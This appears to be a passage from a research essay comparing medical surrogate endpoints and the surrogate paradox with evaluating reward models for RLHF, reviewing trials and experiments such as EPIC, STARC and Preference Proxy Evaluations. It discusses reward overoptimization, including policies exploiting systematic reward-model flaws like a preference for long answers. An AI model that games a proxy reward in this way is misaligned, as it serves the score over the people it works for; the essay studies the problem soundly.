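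Developers of language models can give both treatments to the same prompt, which isn't possible with a patient. They can have the base policy and the trained policy each answer the prompt several times, to average out chance, and record how much the proxy reward changed. Grouping the prompts by this change and comparing the two policies' true rewards within each group would show that the cooking assistant had become worse at quick questions. However, this check requires training a policy first, which an agreement score is supposed to make unnecessary.

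### When the next treatment works differently

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, raises a deeper objection in *Principal Stratification* (2011). He points out that Frangakis and Rubin's definition concerns only the study where researchers measured both the surrogate and the outcome, while people want a surrogate so that they can predict outcomes in a later study that measures only the surrogate. If nothing changed between the two studies, he notes, a simple correlation would be enough. He reports that he and Elias Bareinboim found surrogates that meet the definition but are useless under new conditions, and perfect surrogates that don't meet it.

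A surrogate can pass in one trial and mislead in the next. Suppose that inflammation lowers both a blood marker and a patient's chance of survival. Drug A relieves inflammation in half the patients. In those patients, the marker rises from 0 to 1 and the chance of survival rises from 60% to 80%. In the other half, neither changes. The marker satisfies causal necessity and causal sufficiency in this trial, even in the one-sided version.

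Drug B raises the marker directly from 0 to 1 in every patient. It doesn't relieve inflammation, and it has a side effect that lowers the chance of survival by 5 percentage points. Based on the first trial, we would expect drug B to raise every patient's chance of survival by 20 points. The first trial's data were correct, but they came from a drug that changed the marker by relieving inflammation.

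Conversely, a useful surrogate can lack causal necessity. Suppose a surrogate determines survival, but the first drug tested has a side effect that harms everyone, including patients whose surrogate it does not change. The surrogate then lacks causal necessity in that trial, although it would correctly predict the benefit of a later drug without the side effect.

Dawid and Didelez (2012), in *Imagine a Can Opener*, go further than Pearl and argue that principal stratification is meaningful only in rare cases. Gilbert, Hudgens and Wolfson replied in *Commentary on "Principal Stratification – a Goal or a Tool?"*. They accept that the predictiveness surface is not of ultimate scientific interest, because it describes a surrogate's value in one trial, but they consider it useful for choosing which immune responses to measure in early vaccine trials. Their position seems reasonable. The surface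 can help researchers reject a poor surrogate, but they need other evidence before they trust a good one with a new treatment.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2011), in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*, examine what that evidence would have to include. In one example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to predict the treatment's effect in New York, where a biological marker that lies between the treatment and the disease has a different distribution. If the cities differ only in how the marker responds to the treatment, the researchers can average the disease risks measured at each marker level in Los Angeles, weighting each by how common that level is among treated people in New York.

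Suppose that 10% of treated people with a high marker get the disease, compared with 30% of those with a low marker. If 80% of treated people in Los Angeles have a high marker, their overall risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%. If only 50% do in New York, the predicted risk there is 20%. Correcting for this difference fails if the marker has a different relationship with the disease in New York, and measuring the marker more carefully won't help. Drug B changes this relationship in the inflammation example. Pearl and Bareinboim also show that different causal explanations can fit the same data but require different corrections, so researchers have to know something about the mechanism.

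### Which conditions exclude the paradox?

Some conditions that can rule out the paradox involve only quantities a trial can measure. Ma and colleagues' review includes one set, from Wu and colleagues in 2011. Let f(s, 1) be the average outcome of treated patients with surrogate value s, and f(s, 0) the average for untreated patients with that value. The conditions are that f never falls as s increases in one of the two groups, and that f(s, 1) is at least as high as f(s, 0) for every s.

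Suppose also that the treatment shifts the surrogate upward, so that patients are at least as likely to exceed any given value with the treatment as without it. The treatment then can't worsen the average outcome. If f(s, 0) never falls with s, the argument has two steps:

- Give untreated patients the treated group's distribution of surrogate values, but keep the average outcome for each value the same. The overall average can't fall, because higher values go with outcomes that are at least as good.
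- Replace f(s, 0) with f(s, 1). The average again can't fall, and the result is the average outcome of the treated group.

The example of the frail and fit patients fails these conditions, as it should, because treated patients do worse than untreated patients with the same surrogate value. The colon cancer example also fails them, even though the treatment raises survival by 8 points. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary to exclude the paradox, so a developer who required them would reject some good surrogates. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) proposes other criteria that also use only observed data.

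VanderWeele's conditions address the three causes more directly. They apply within every group of patients who share the same common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. In each group, the treatment must not lower the surrogate, a higher surrogate must not worsen the average outcome, and the treatment must not do harm by another path. Since nobody can be sure of having measured every common cause, researchers have to assume much of this:

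| Condition | Can researchers test it? |
|---|---|
| The treatment shifts the surrogate upward | Yes, in any trial that measures the surrogate |
| Patients with higher surrogate values do at least as well | Yes, but only in a trial that records outcomes |
| At each surrogate value, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones | Yes, but only in a trial that records outcomes |
| Raising the surrogate does no harm in any group with the same common causes | Only for the common causes they have measured |
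| The treatment does no harm by another path | Only for the paths they have measured |
| The earlier relationship holds for a new treatment | Not until they have outcomes for that treatment |

The conditions that can be checked only with outcome data are of limited use by themselves, because once a trial has recorded outcomes, researchers can see directly whether the treatment worked. They need a surrogate for the next treatment, for which they must assume that the conditions still hold.

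Developers can test some of these conditions more easily than doctors can. They can pad an answer without adding content and ask people, or a trusted model, whether it has become more useful. Padding changes the length but not the writer's knowledge, so the test separates the effect of length from that of the common cause. Developers can also use several surrogates together, which may cover paths that a single one misses. *Criteria for Multiple Surrogates* (Luo, Cai and Geng, 2019) develops criteria for doing this. For the cooking assistant, a separate check for allergens would cover one such path, but only if a developer thinks to add it.

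Even when a treatment improves the average outcome, it may leave many individuals worse off. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate, a better surrogate never worsens anyone's outcome, and Prentice's fourth condition holds. The treatment increases the share of good outcomes by 3 percentage points, yet 23.5% of patients have a bad outcome because of it. Of the existing criteria that Ma and colleagues examined, only one rules this out without further assumptions. It requires that the surrogate have just two values and that the treatment affect the outcome only through the surrogate. Similarly, the average true reward could rise even though training made the answers to many prompts worse.

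Since no test can exclude the paradox for a new treatment, it may be more useful to estimate how likely it is, using data from many trials. In the earlier example, each point gained on the surrogate predicted one point of benefit, and a trial-level R² of 0.75 left a prediction error with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the errors are normally distributed, a drug that raises the surrogate by 1 point has a 16% chance of making the outcome worse, and the chance falls to about 2% for a drug that raises it by 2 points.

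These probabilities assume that the new drug resembles the earlier ones. Drug B does not, and a reward model with a new kind of flaw likewise differs from earlier reward models. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) relaxes this assumption. It lets the relationship between surrogate and outcome differ between an earlier study and a new one, and calculates how often the paradox would result. Researchers still have to decide how large a difference is plausible.

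## Which medical surrogates failed when treatments acted on them?

In each of four randomized trials, a treatment moved a credible surrogate in the direction that doctors wanted, and yet more patients died or broke bones:

| Treatment | Patients | Surrogate | Outcome, compared with controls (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide after a heart attack | 1,498 | Extra heartbeats fell by 80% or more in most patients | 2.38 times the risk of death or cardiac arrest (1.59–3.57) |
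| Sodium fluoride for osteoporosis | 202 | Spine density rose by 35% | 3.0 times as many fractures outside the spine (about 1.9–4.8) |
| Torcetrapib for high cardiovascular risk | 15,067 | HDL cholesterol rose by 72% | 1.58 times the rate of death (1.14–2.19) |
| Intensive control of blood sugar in diabetes | 10,251 | Average blood sugar fell further than in controls | 1.22 times the rate of death (1.01–1.46) |

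The interval for fluoride is a rough calculation from the number of fractures. It is probably too narrow, because one woman can break several bones.

Before these trials, all four surrogates were biologically plausible and clearly associated with outcomes across patients, but there was no convincing evidence that treatment effects on the surrogates predicted treatment effects on outcomes across trials.

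### Suppressing a warning sign

Patients who have frequent extra heartbeats from the lower chambers of the heart after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Wiki Journal Club's *CAST I* cites data linking short runs of rapid beats more than a week after the attack to twice the risk of sudden cardiac death. Doctors hoped that suppressing the irregular beats would save lives, but the trials of the 1970s and 1980s were too small to show whether it did.

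The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) had an unusually strict design. Patients first tried encainide, flecainide or moricizine, and the trial then randomized only those who responded, giving them either the drug that had worked for them or a placebo. A drug counted as working if it eliminated 80% of the extra beats or 90% of the runs of rapid beats. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), a drug met this standard in 75% of the first 2,309 recruits.

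The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial after an average follow-up of ten months. By then, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. That is one extra case for every 21 patients treated. Every patient had responded beforehand, so a failure to change the surrogate could not explain the result. Moricizine did no better in a second trial, where 17 of 665 patients died or had a cardiac arrest during their first two weeks on it, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it.

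Without a placebo group, the drugs could have seemed to help the same patients. Patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had a 41% lower risk of dying from an irregular heartbeat than patients whose beats were hard to suppress, or 34% lower after adjusting for other differences in their health. The easily suppressed group was at lower risk to begin with, and the drugs raised that risk. But a doctor who gave everyone the drugs would have seen that patients whose beats were suppressed survived more often than the rest.

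The original investigators could not explain the deaths. Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues (1995), in *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment*, proposed that the drugs made ischemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, more dangerous. They counted each patient's first episode of chest pain, nonfatal heart attack or sudden death. The totals were almost equal, 131 on the drugs and 129 on placebo, but 55 of the episodes on the drugs were fatal (42%), compared with 17 on placebo (13%).

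On this account, the drugs made survivable episodes fatal rather than causing more of them. The surrogate would miss this effect, because counting extra beats on an ordinary day does not show how the heart will respond when its blood supply falters. The argument assumes that the sudden deaths began with ischemia, which their timing supports but does not prove. Similarly, checking a reward model only on ordinary prompts does not show how it will behave on unusual ones.

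### More bone, but weaker bone

Evidence besides the link between bone density and fractures also supported fluoride. Women in parts of North Dakota with more fluoride in their drinking water had few spinal fractures, and studies without control groups suggested that fluoride treatment prevented fractures.

In a four-year trial reported in 1990, researchers randomly assigned 202 women with osteoporosis and earlier spinal fractures to take calcium with either 75 milligrams of sodium fluoride a day or a placebo. Compared with placebo, fluoride raised bone density by 35% in the spine and by 10% and 12% at two sites in the hip. By SABRE's later threshold, a 4.6% gain in hip density predicts at least a halving of spine fractures. Both hip gains were more than twice that, although the threshold applies to the whole hip after two years.

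The fluoride group had 163 new spinal fractures and the placebo group had 136, a difference that could be due to chance. The fluoride group also had 72 fractures elsewhere in the body, compared with 24 in the placebo group.

The most likely explanation is that fluoride changed the quality of bone as well as the amount. It mostly added spongy bone, which makes up much of the spine, and the new bone may have been weaker than normal. In the shaft of the forearm, which is mainly hard outer bone, density fell by 4%. A spine scan would miss both problems because it measures only how much mineral the spine contains. This is another case in which a treatment could affect the outcome in ways the surrogate didn't measure.

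Researchers still disagreed about how far to generalize from this trial. In an exchange of letters, Kanis, Mallette and colleagues' *Effect of fluoride on postmenopausal osteoporosis*, critics argued that the trial's design may have magnified the risks of fluoride and minimized the benefits. The dose may be one reason, since the daily tablet contained about 34 milligrams of fluoride itself, and a pooled analysis of small, varied trials suggests that less than 20 milligrams a day might reduce fractures.

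Haguenauer, Shea and colleagues (2000) reviewed fluoride trials in *Fluoride for treating postmenopausal osteoporosis*. They concluded that fluoride does not reduce spinal fractures and that higher doses increase the risk of other fractures. If the dose does determine whether fluoride is harmful, it is analogous to optimization strength in training.

### HDL cholesterol and two separate errors

Doctors call HDL the "good" cholesterol because people with more of it have fewer heart attacks. The drug torcetrapib raises HDL cholesterol by blocking CETP, a protein that exchanges fats between HDL and other particles in the blood. Genetic studies seemed to support this approach, because people with certain variants of the CETP gene have more HDL cholesterol, less LDL ("bad") cholesterol, and less heart disease (Armitage, Holmes and Preiss).

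The ILLUMINATE trial compared torcetrapib plus a statin with the statin alone. After a year, HDL cholesterol had risen 72% and LDL cholesterol had fallen 25% in patients on torcetrapib, so both surrogates had improved. But these patients had major cardiovascular events at 1.25 times the control group's rate (1.09–1.44), and the investigators ended the trial early because of the increase in these events and in deaths.

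The main suspected cause is aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt and lose potassium. *The Off-Target Effects of Torcetrapib* reports that torcetrapib triggers aldosterone release and that this effect does not depend on blocking CETP. In ILLUMINATE, aldosterone and blood pressure rose, and deaths were more common among treated patients whose potassium had fallen by more than the median.

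Aldosterone could obviously do harm by raising blood pressure, but the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose blood pressure rose more had a lower death rate. Deaths from other causes also increased, and the cause was not conclusively known. As in CAST, comparisons among treated patients are weak evidence in either direction. Still, the most likely reason that patients did worse with torcetrapib than without it is that the drug had a harmful effect that didn't act through the surrogate.

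That explains the harm, but not why so much extra HDL cholesterol failed to help. Later trials tested whether raising HDL helps, using drugs without torcetrapib's side effects. Researchers stopped major trials of two of these drugs, dalcetrapib and evacetrapib, because a benefit had become unlikely. A fourth CETP drug, anacetrapib, did have a benefit in REVEAL, a trial with 30,000 patients. In remarks for PACE-CME, a medical education site, the cardiologist Stephen Nicholls attributes this benefit to lowering harmful cholesterol and says it had nothing to do with raising HDL.

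HDL cholesterol and heart health therefore seem to have a common cause. Other features of a healthy metabolism probably both raise HDL and protect the heart. The gene variants could not show whether HDL itself protects the heart, because they also lower LDL cholesterol. Even in the torcetrapib studies, the treated patients who reached the highest HDL levels had fewer cardiovascular events. HDL still predicted which patients would do well, as in the example of the frail and fit patients, even though the drug made the average outcome worse.

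### Blood sugar and a disputed cause

The surrogate in the fourth trial was HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months. *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) cites earlier studies in which each additional percentage point of HbA1c was associated with an 18% higher risk of cardiovascular events and a 12% to 14% higher risk of death. Some guidelines already recommended near-normal levels for selected patients.

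ACCORD (Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes) assigned patients with type 2 diabetes and high cardiovascular risk to one of two HbA1c targets. The intensive group aimed for below 6.0% and reached a median of 6.4%, while the standard group aimed for 7.0% to 7.9% and reached 7.5%. If the earlier associations were causal, this 1.1-point gap should have reduced cardiovascular events by about 17% and deaths by about 13%.

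The prediction for cardiovascular events may have been right, since their rate was 10% lower in the intensive group, with a confidence interval from 22% lower to 4% higher. The prediction for deaths was wrong, since 257 patients died in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group. The investigators ended the intensive treatment after an average of 3.5 years, when there had been one extra death for every 95 patients treated. The intensive group had a 24% lower rate of nonfatal heart attacks but a 35% higher rate of death from cardiovascular causes, so a surrogate that works for one outcome may fail for a closely related one.

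Intensive treatment may have caused the excess deaths through effects that the surrogate did not measure. The intensive group took more drugs, gained more weight and had about three times as many episodes of hypoglycemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, that required medical help. But the investigators classified only one death in each group as probably related to hypoglycemia, and their exploratory analyses of hypoglycemia, weight and individual drugs did not explain the excess deaths. Isolating the effect of any one drug was very hard because doctors had adjusted each patient's drugs to the assigned target and the patient's response.

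Another large trial, ADVANCE, makes it less likely that the low blood sugar average was itself to blame. *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes*, a review of these trials, reports the following results:

| | ACCORD | ADVANCE |
|---|---|---|
| Median HbA1c at the start | 8.1% | 7.2% |
| Median HbA1c with intensive treatment | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Severe hypoglycemia, intensive v. standard | 16.2% v. 5.1% | 2.7% v. 1.0% |
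| Change in deaths | 22% more | 7% fewer (not significant) |

Both intensive groups reached the same level, but deaths clearly increased only in ACCORD. The difference could be due to how quickly patients reached that level, the drugs they took to reach it or the patients themselves. A reward model's score has the same limitation, because two policies can reach the same proxy reward through different behavior.

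*Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk*, a 2026 review, notes that later analyses of ACCORD pointed to a starting HbA1c above 8.5%, nerve damage and a history of taking aspirin, although many researchers had suspected hypoglycemia. If these patient characteristics made the difference, ACCORD would be an example of VanderWeele's third cause, in which the treatment changes the surrogate in people whom that change harms.

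The original subgroup results only modestly support this explanation. Patients who started at 8.0% or below, or who had no previous cardiovascular event, seemed to have fewer cardiovascular events with intensive treatment. But the effect on deaths was similar in every subgroup. Gerstein and colleagues also calculated that their 15 secondary tests had a 54% chance of producing at least one false positive.

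Even the direction of the effect in ACCORD is disputed. A 2023 reanalysis, *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, adjusts for patients who switched treatments and concludes that intensive treatment was protective. Such adjustments depend on assumptions about why patients switched. ACCORD is the least certain of the four failures because its original confidence interval only just excluded no effect.

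### A benefit that the surrogate missed

A surrogate can also fail by staying the same while patients get better. The statisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets described an example in 1996. People with chronic granulomatous disease, a rare inherited disorder, get repeated serious infections because their white blood cells cannot properly make superoxide and related substances that kill microbes. Laboratory and patient studies suggested that the drug interferon gamma could partly correct this defect, so superoxide production was a natural surrogate.

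*A controlled trial of interferon gamma to prevent infection* (1991) reports on 128 patients with a median age of 15, who received the drug or a placebo for up to a year. Serious infections occurred in 14 of the 63 patients on interferon gamma and 30 of the 65 on placebo. These counts give a risk ratio of about 0.48, with a confidence interval from roughly 0.28 to 0.82. Superoxide production, the surrogate, did not change significantly, so the drug presumably helped patients fight infection in a way that bypassed it.

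If the investigators had measured only superoxide, they would probably have abandoned a useful drug. Nobody knows how often useful drugs are abandoned this way, because a treatment that fails to improve the surrogate rarely gets a long and expensive trial of its effect on outcomes. Similarly, a developer who discards every reward model with a low agreement score can't discover whether any of them would have worked well unless they train policies on some of them.

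### How often do surrogates hold up?

These five trials are famous because their results were surprising, so they don't show how often surrogates fail. Systematic reviews are a better guide, but they mostly measure how well surrogates have been studied and how closely surrogates track outcomes, not how often relying on one leads to a harmful decision.

*Proxy Praxis* (2025), by the Institute for Progress (IFP), describes a 2024 systematic review of 37 surrogates in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, the reviewers found no published meta-analysis that related treatment effects on the surrogate to effects on patients' outcomes. These 22 are untested by this standard and may include good surrogates. Of the other 15, only 3 had consistently strong associations between the two effects.

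Surrogates in cancer have a similar record. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* cites a review of 15 validation studies by the FDA in which only one found a strong correlation between the surrogate and overall survival. When the correlation is weak, a drug's effect on the surrogate poorly predicts whether, or by how much, the drug will extend patients' lives, though this doesn't mean that the drug shortens them.

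A surrogate can predict survival well in one disease and poorly in another. IFP calls progression-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer getting worse, highly predictive of overall survival in advanced colorectal cancer, but reports that it has little validity in breast cancer. Regulators used it to approve bevacizumab for breast cancer, then withdrew the approval after later studies found no effect on survival. Molenberghs reports a trial-level R² of 0.57 for colorectal cancer, so "highly predictive" may be too generous even there.

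The number of drug approvals that regulators withdraw is a poor measure of how often surrogates fail. Under the FDA's accelerated approval program, companies can sell a drug based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, but they must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. According to IFP, several analyses have found that cancer drugs typically stay on the market even if later studies fail to show longer survival.

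Regulators sometimes accept a surrogate despite evidence against it. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it reduced amyloid plaques in the brain, although large trials of other treatments had already shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow cognitive decline. According to the Federation of American Scientists, FDA statisticians found no association between changes in amyloid and patients' outcomes in the drug's main trials. The manufacturer later withdrew the drug.

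Other surrogates have performed well. IFP cites blood pressure as a fully validated surrogate for preventing strokes, and bone density passed SABRE's tests despite the failure of fluoride.

Two results from November 2026 show that the outcome can still be hard to predict. Inclisiran, which lowers LDL cholesterol, reduced major cardiovascular events in a late-stage trial, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Inclisiran reduced major adverse cardiovascular events in topline phase 3 ORION-4 results* (2026). The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reports that the drug pelacarsen cut lipoprotein(a), another cholesterol-carrying particle, by an average of 78% in more than 8,300 patients but had no clear effect on cardiovascular outcomes.

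Pelacarsen's surrogate, lipoprotein(a), had seemed especially credible because human genetics had long supported it as a cause of cardiovascular disease (Campbell, 2026, *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*). Genetic evidence is less likely than an ordinary correlation to reflect a common cause, because people inherit their gene variants before their habits and illnesses can affect the result. But this evidence concerns lifelong differences in lipoprotein(a), whereas the trial tested a reduction that began after patients had developed cardiovascular disease.

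## How well have agreement scores predicted the results of training?

SABRE could draw on existing drug trials, but researchers who want to test an agreement score usually have to train the policies themselves. This is expensive, so several of the best-known experiments compared ten reward models or fewer.

### A maze and a mirage

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in PointMaze, a simulation in which an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned four reward functions using data from a program that knew the true reward. They fitted one directly to true rewards and another to comparisons between attempts. They learned the other two with two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward function from an expert's behavior while training a policy.

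The researchers then trained new policies from scratch on each finished reward function, both in the original maze and in a second maze with the wall in a different place. They also included Mirage, the reward they had designed to fool distance measures. The returns below are averages over nine training runs, measured by the true reward, and numbers closer to zero are better:

| Reward used for training | EPIC distance, random movement | EPIC distance, mixed movement | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
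|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to true rewards | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, the correlation between distance under random movement and return in the original maze is −0.99, but the rewards form two groups. Two are very close to the true reward and produced good policies, while the other two are far from it and produced terrible ones. Four points in two groups can show that EPIC distinguishes good rewards from terrible ones, but not that it can choose between two good ones. In the changed maze, the reward fitted to comparisons did better than the one fitted to true rewards, although its distance from the true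 reward was about twice as large. It also did better than the true reward, so differences of about a point probably reflect the training process more than the reward.

Mirage has the smallest distance of the five under random movement, yet policies trained on it did about as badly as the worst of the others. Adding Mirage weakens the correlation under random movement from −0.99 to −0.60. Under mixed movement, which sometimes reached the misleading spot, the correlation changes much less, from −0.91 to −0.85. Gleave and colleagues deliberately built Mirage to be misleading, so it isn't evidence of how often learned reward functions contain such errors, but the drop under random movement shows that a correlation from a handful of rewards depends heavily on which rewards the researchers include.

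The training procedure also affected the results. The policies that AIRL trained alongside its reward functions scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, about as well as policies trained on the true reward. New policies trained on the finished AIRL rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7, so a single distance from the true reward can't predict both results. The first policies had learned from a reward function that kept changing as they improved, and the finished version seems to have given sensible rewards only for the kind of movement those policies already made.

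### Many rewards, but random ones

Skalse and colleagues avoided the problem of small samples by using environments small enough to solve by computation. They generated random environments, drew several random reward functions for each, and compared 49,152 pairs of rewards. They computed the regret for each pair and then how closely it correlated with each of 223 measures, most of which combined a canonical form with a way of measuring size and distance:

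| Canonical form | Size and distance measured by | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Root of summed squares | 0.778 |
| DARD | Root of summed squares | 0.782 |
| Value-adjusted levelling (STARC) | Root of summed squares | 0.856 |
| Value-adjusted levelling (STARC) | Sum of absolute values | 0.873 |
| EPIC | Largest single value | 0.052 |

The last row uses the same canonical form as the first, but it normalizes each reward by its largest value (weighted by how likely each step is) and then measures only the largest difference. This leaves out nearly everything else about the two rewards, and the correlation almost disappears. A developer who reports "an EPIC-style distance" therefore has to specify the normalization and the difference measure as carefully as the canonical form.

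STARC consistently did better than EPIC. Its value-adjusted levelling beat EPIC's canonical form in 40 of the 42 combinations of size and distance measures. Predicting regret with a straight line gives a typical error of 63% of the standard deviation of regret with standard EPIC and 49% with the better STARC measure. With so many pairs, chance is unlikely to explain this difference, even though the researchers tried hundreds of measures.

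It is less clear whether the result applies to reward models that people would use. Random rewards include pairs that are nearly opposite, whereas developers usually choose among candidates that all resemble the true reward to some extent. A correlation shrinks when the distances cover a narrower range. If they varied only a quarter as much and the scatter around the line stayed the same, the correlation of 0.856 would fall to about 0.38. The experiment also used perfectly optimal policies, so it left out any variation that training introduces.

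### Ninety pairs from ten reward models

Wen and colleagues ran a similar test with language models. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-instruct-8B on about 105,000 comparisons, reversing the labels on a different share of the comparisons at random for each one. They then used each reward model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs.

For each pair, they measured accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used set of prompts with better and worse answers. They measured the result of training as the share of the possible gain that the proxy delivered:

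(true reward after optimizing the proxy − true reward of the base policy) / (true reward after optimizing the true reward − true reward of the base policy)

The Pearson correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling (n = 1,280) and 0.64 for PPO without a KL penalty. Wen and colleagues think best-of-n sampling is more predictable because it is a more local and stable form of optimization. Reward models with similar accuracy still produced quite different results under both methods.

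They also checked how good a policy a developer would get by choosing the most accurate proxy. They scored this choice 1 if its policy was the best of the nine, ½ if second, ⅓ if third, and so on. The average score was 0.63 for best-of-n sampling and 0.52 for PPO. Choosing at random would average 0.31, so accuracy helped, but the most accurate reward model often did not produce the best policy.

The 90 pairs are not independent observations. Accuracy is the same whichever of the two reward models is treated as the true reward, so there are only 45 different accuracy values. Each policy also appears in nine pairs, so a reward model that happens to train badly affects all nine. For the PPO correlation of 0.64, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.75 for 90 independent observations and 0.02 to 0.90 for 10. Neither interval is exactly right, but the wider one is probably closer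 because the experiment has only ten sources of variation between reward models.

A separate comparison of KL penalties also suggests that the figure is unstable. It included another round of PPO with no penalty, using the same ten reward models, and the rank correlation between accuracy and the result of training was 0.48, compared with 0.61 in the main experiment.

### Random mistakes are mild mistakes

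Reversing labels at random also makes the test easier than real reward modeling. Suppose 90% of people prefer a clear recipe to a vague one. If researchers reverse 20% of the labels, the clear recipe wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the comparisons. A preference of 60% becomes 56%. The majority preference stays the same, so a reward model with enough data would still learn the right order, with smaller margins. Mistakes come from noise in a limited dataset.

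A reward model that has learned to prefer long answers makes the same mistake on every prompt, and a policy can learn to exploit it. Two reward models could both have 75% accuracy, one because of scattered noise and the other because it consistently prefers longer answers, but the second would probably be much more dangerous to optimize.

Wen and colleagues also tried two other sources of disagreement, using best-of-n sampling. In one test, they trained reward models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on the same data. In the other, they trained each reward model on a different amount of the data. The correlation was considerably lower in the second test. They suggest that those reward models may have been too similar in accuracy, which would be another case of a correlation shrinking with the range of scores.

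### Can a better test set help?

The usual test set has two answers per prompt. When Wen and colleagues used five, which gives ten pairs per prompt, the rank correlation between agreement scores and the result of training rose slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n sampling and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. The best measure they tried, called ξ, reached 0.68 and 0.69. It orders the answers by true reward and measures how much the proxy's ranking changes from each answer to the next. Calibration, which compares a reward model's margins with how often the preferred answer really is better, was a poor predictor, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06.

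Using five answers per prompt may help partly because it provides more data. With the total number of answers fixed, adding answers per prompt was still generally better than adding prompts, though the advantage faded as the test set grew. But ranking five answers takes more human comparisons than ranking two. With the number of comparisons fixed, extra answers per prompt still helped for best-of-n sampling but made no significant difference for PPO.

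Which test answers were most informative also depended on the optimization method. Accuracy best predicted the results of best-of-n sampling when the test compared middling answers with poor ones, and the results of PPO when it compared very good answers with middling ones. This is probably because PPO moved the policy further, so a larger share of the answers the reward model scored in training were very good. Drawing the test answers from the policy itself mattered less, since accuracy on answers from other language models predicted the results about as well.

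### What accuracy should imply about overoptimization

Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would tell us in an ideal case. Suppose that the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. Optimization then favors answers with lucky noise as well as good answers, so only part of any gain in proxy reward is real. They computed this part numerically, but it also has an exact formula. If a is the pairwise accuracy, then

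real share of the proxy gain = sin²(π(a − ½))

| Pairwise accuracy | Real share of the proxy gain |
|---|---|
| 60% | 10% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% |

In this ideal case, accuracy would be all a developer needs, because it determines the real share exactly. Going from 70% to 80% accuracy would nearly double the true reward for the same proxy reward. When accuracy is above 50%, the real share is positive, so optimization could not do harm on average.

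The trained reward models did not all fit the curve. When the reward model trained on clean labels served as the true reward, true reward hardly fell as best-of-n sampling got stronger. When a reward model trained with 15% of its labels reversed served as the true reward, true reward eventually declined for almost every proxy, although accuracy was similar in some of the pairs. Independent, normally distributed noise can't produce a decline, so the noise in these models can't be both independent and normally distributed. Accuracy alone did not predict which pairs would show a decline, even though their errors came from random label noise.

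### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

All of these experiments used a known function or a trained model as the true reward. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used human judgments instead. It introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations and tested it with nine publicly available reward models.

The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and every reward model scored the same answers. For each reward model and prompt, they paired the highest-scoring answer, as the preferred one, with a lower-scoring answer. They then trained a copy of the language model on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers without generating new ones during training. They put the nine trained copies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare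 answers from two anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes in six days.

The benchmark's accuracy scores come from earlier Chatbot Arena votes:

| Reward model | Accuracy on human preferences | Arena score of its policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| *No further training* | | *1178* |
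| Skywork-8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork-27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 1172 |

Each Arena score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The best policy scored 44 points higher than the worst, which on the usual scale means that users would prefer it to the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the model they started from, including the one trained on Skywork-8B, which had the third-highest accuracy.

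Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the results of training. With nine reward models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.95, so the score could explain anywhere from 5% to 90% of the variation in policy quality (R²). The 12,190 votes make each policy's score more precise, but the interval is still wide because there are so few reward models.

The interval also doesn't account for choosing the best of many scores. On the human preference data alone, the researchers examined seven metrics in each of seven prompt categories. If 49 independent scores had no relationship with policy quality, there would still be a 31% chance that at least one reached a correlation of 0.77. The real scores overlap a great deal, so the chance is lower, but the best of 49 will usually look better than it is. Plain accuracy over all prompts, the obvious score to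 choose in advance, has a correlation of 0.71.

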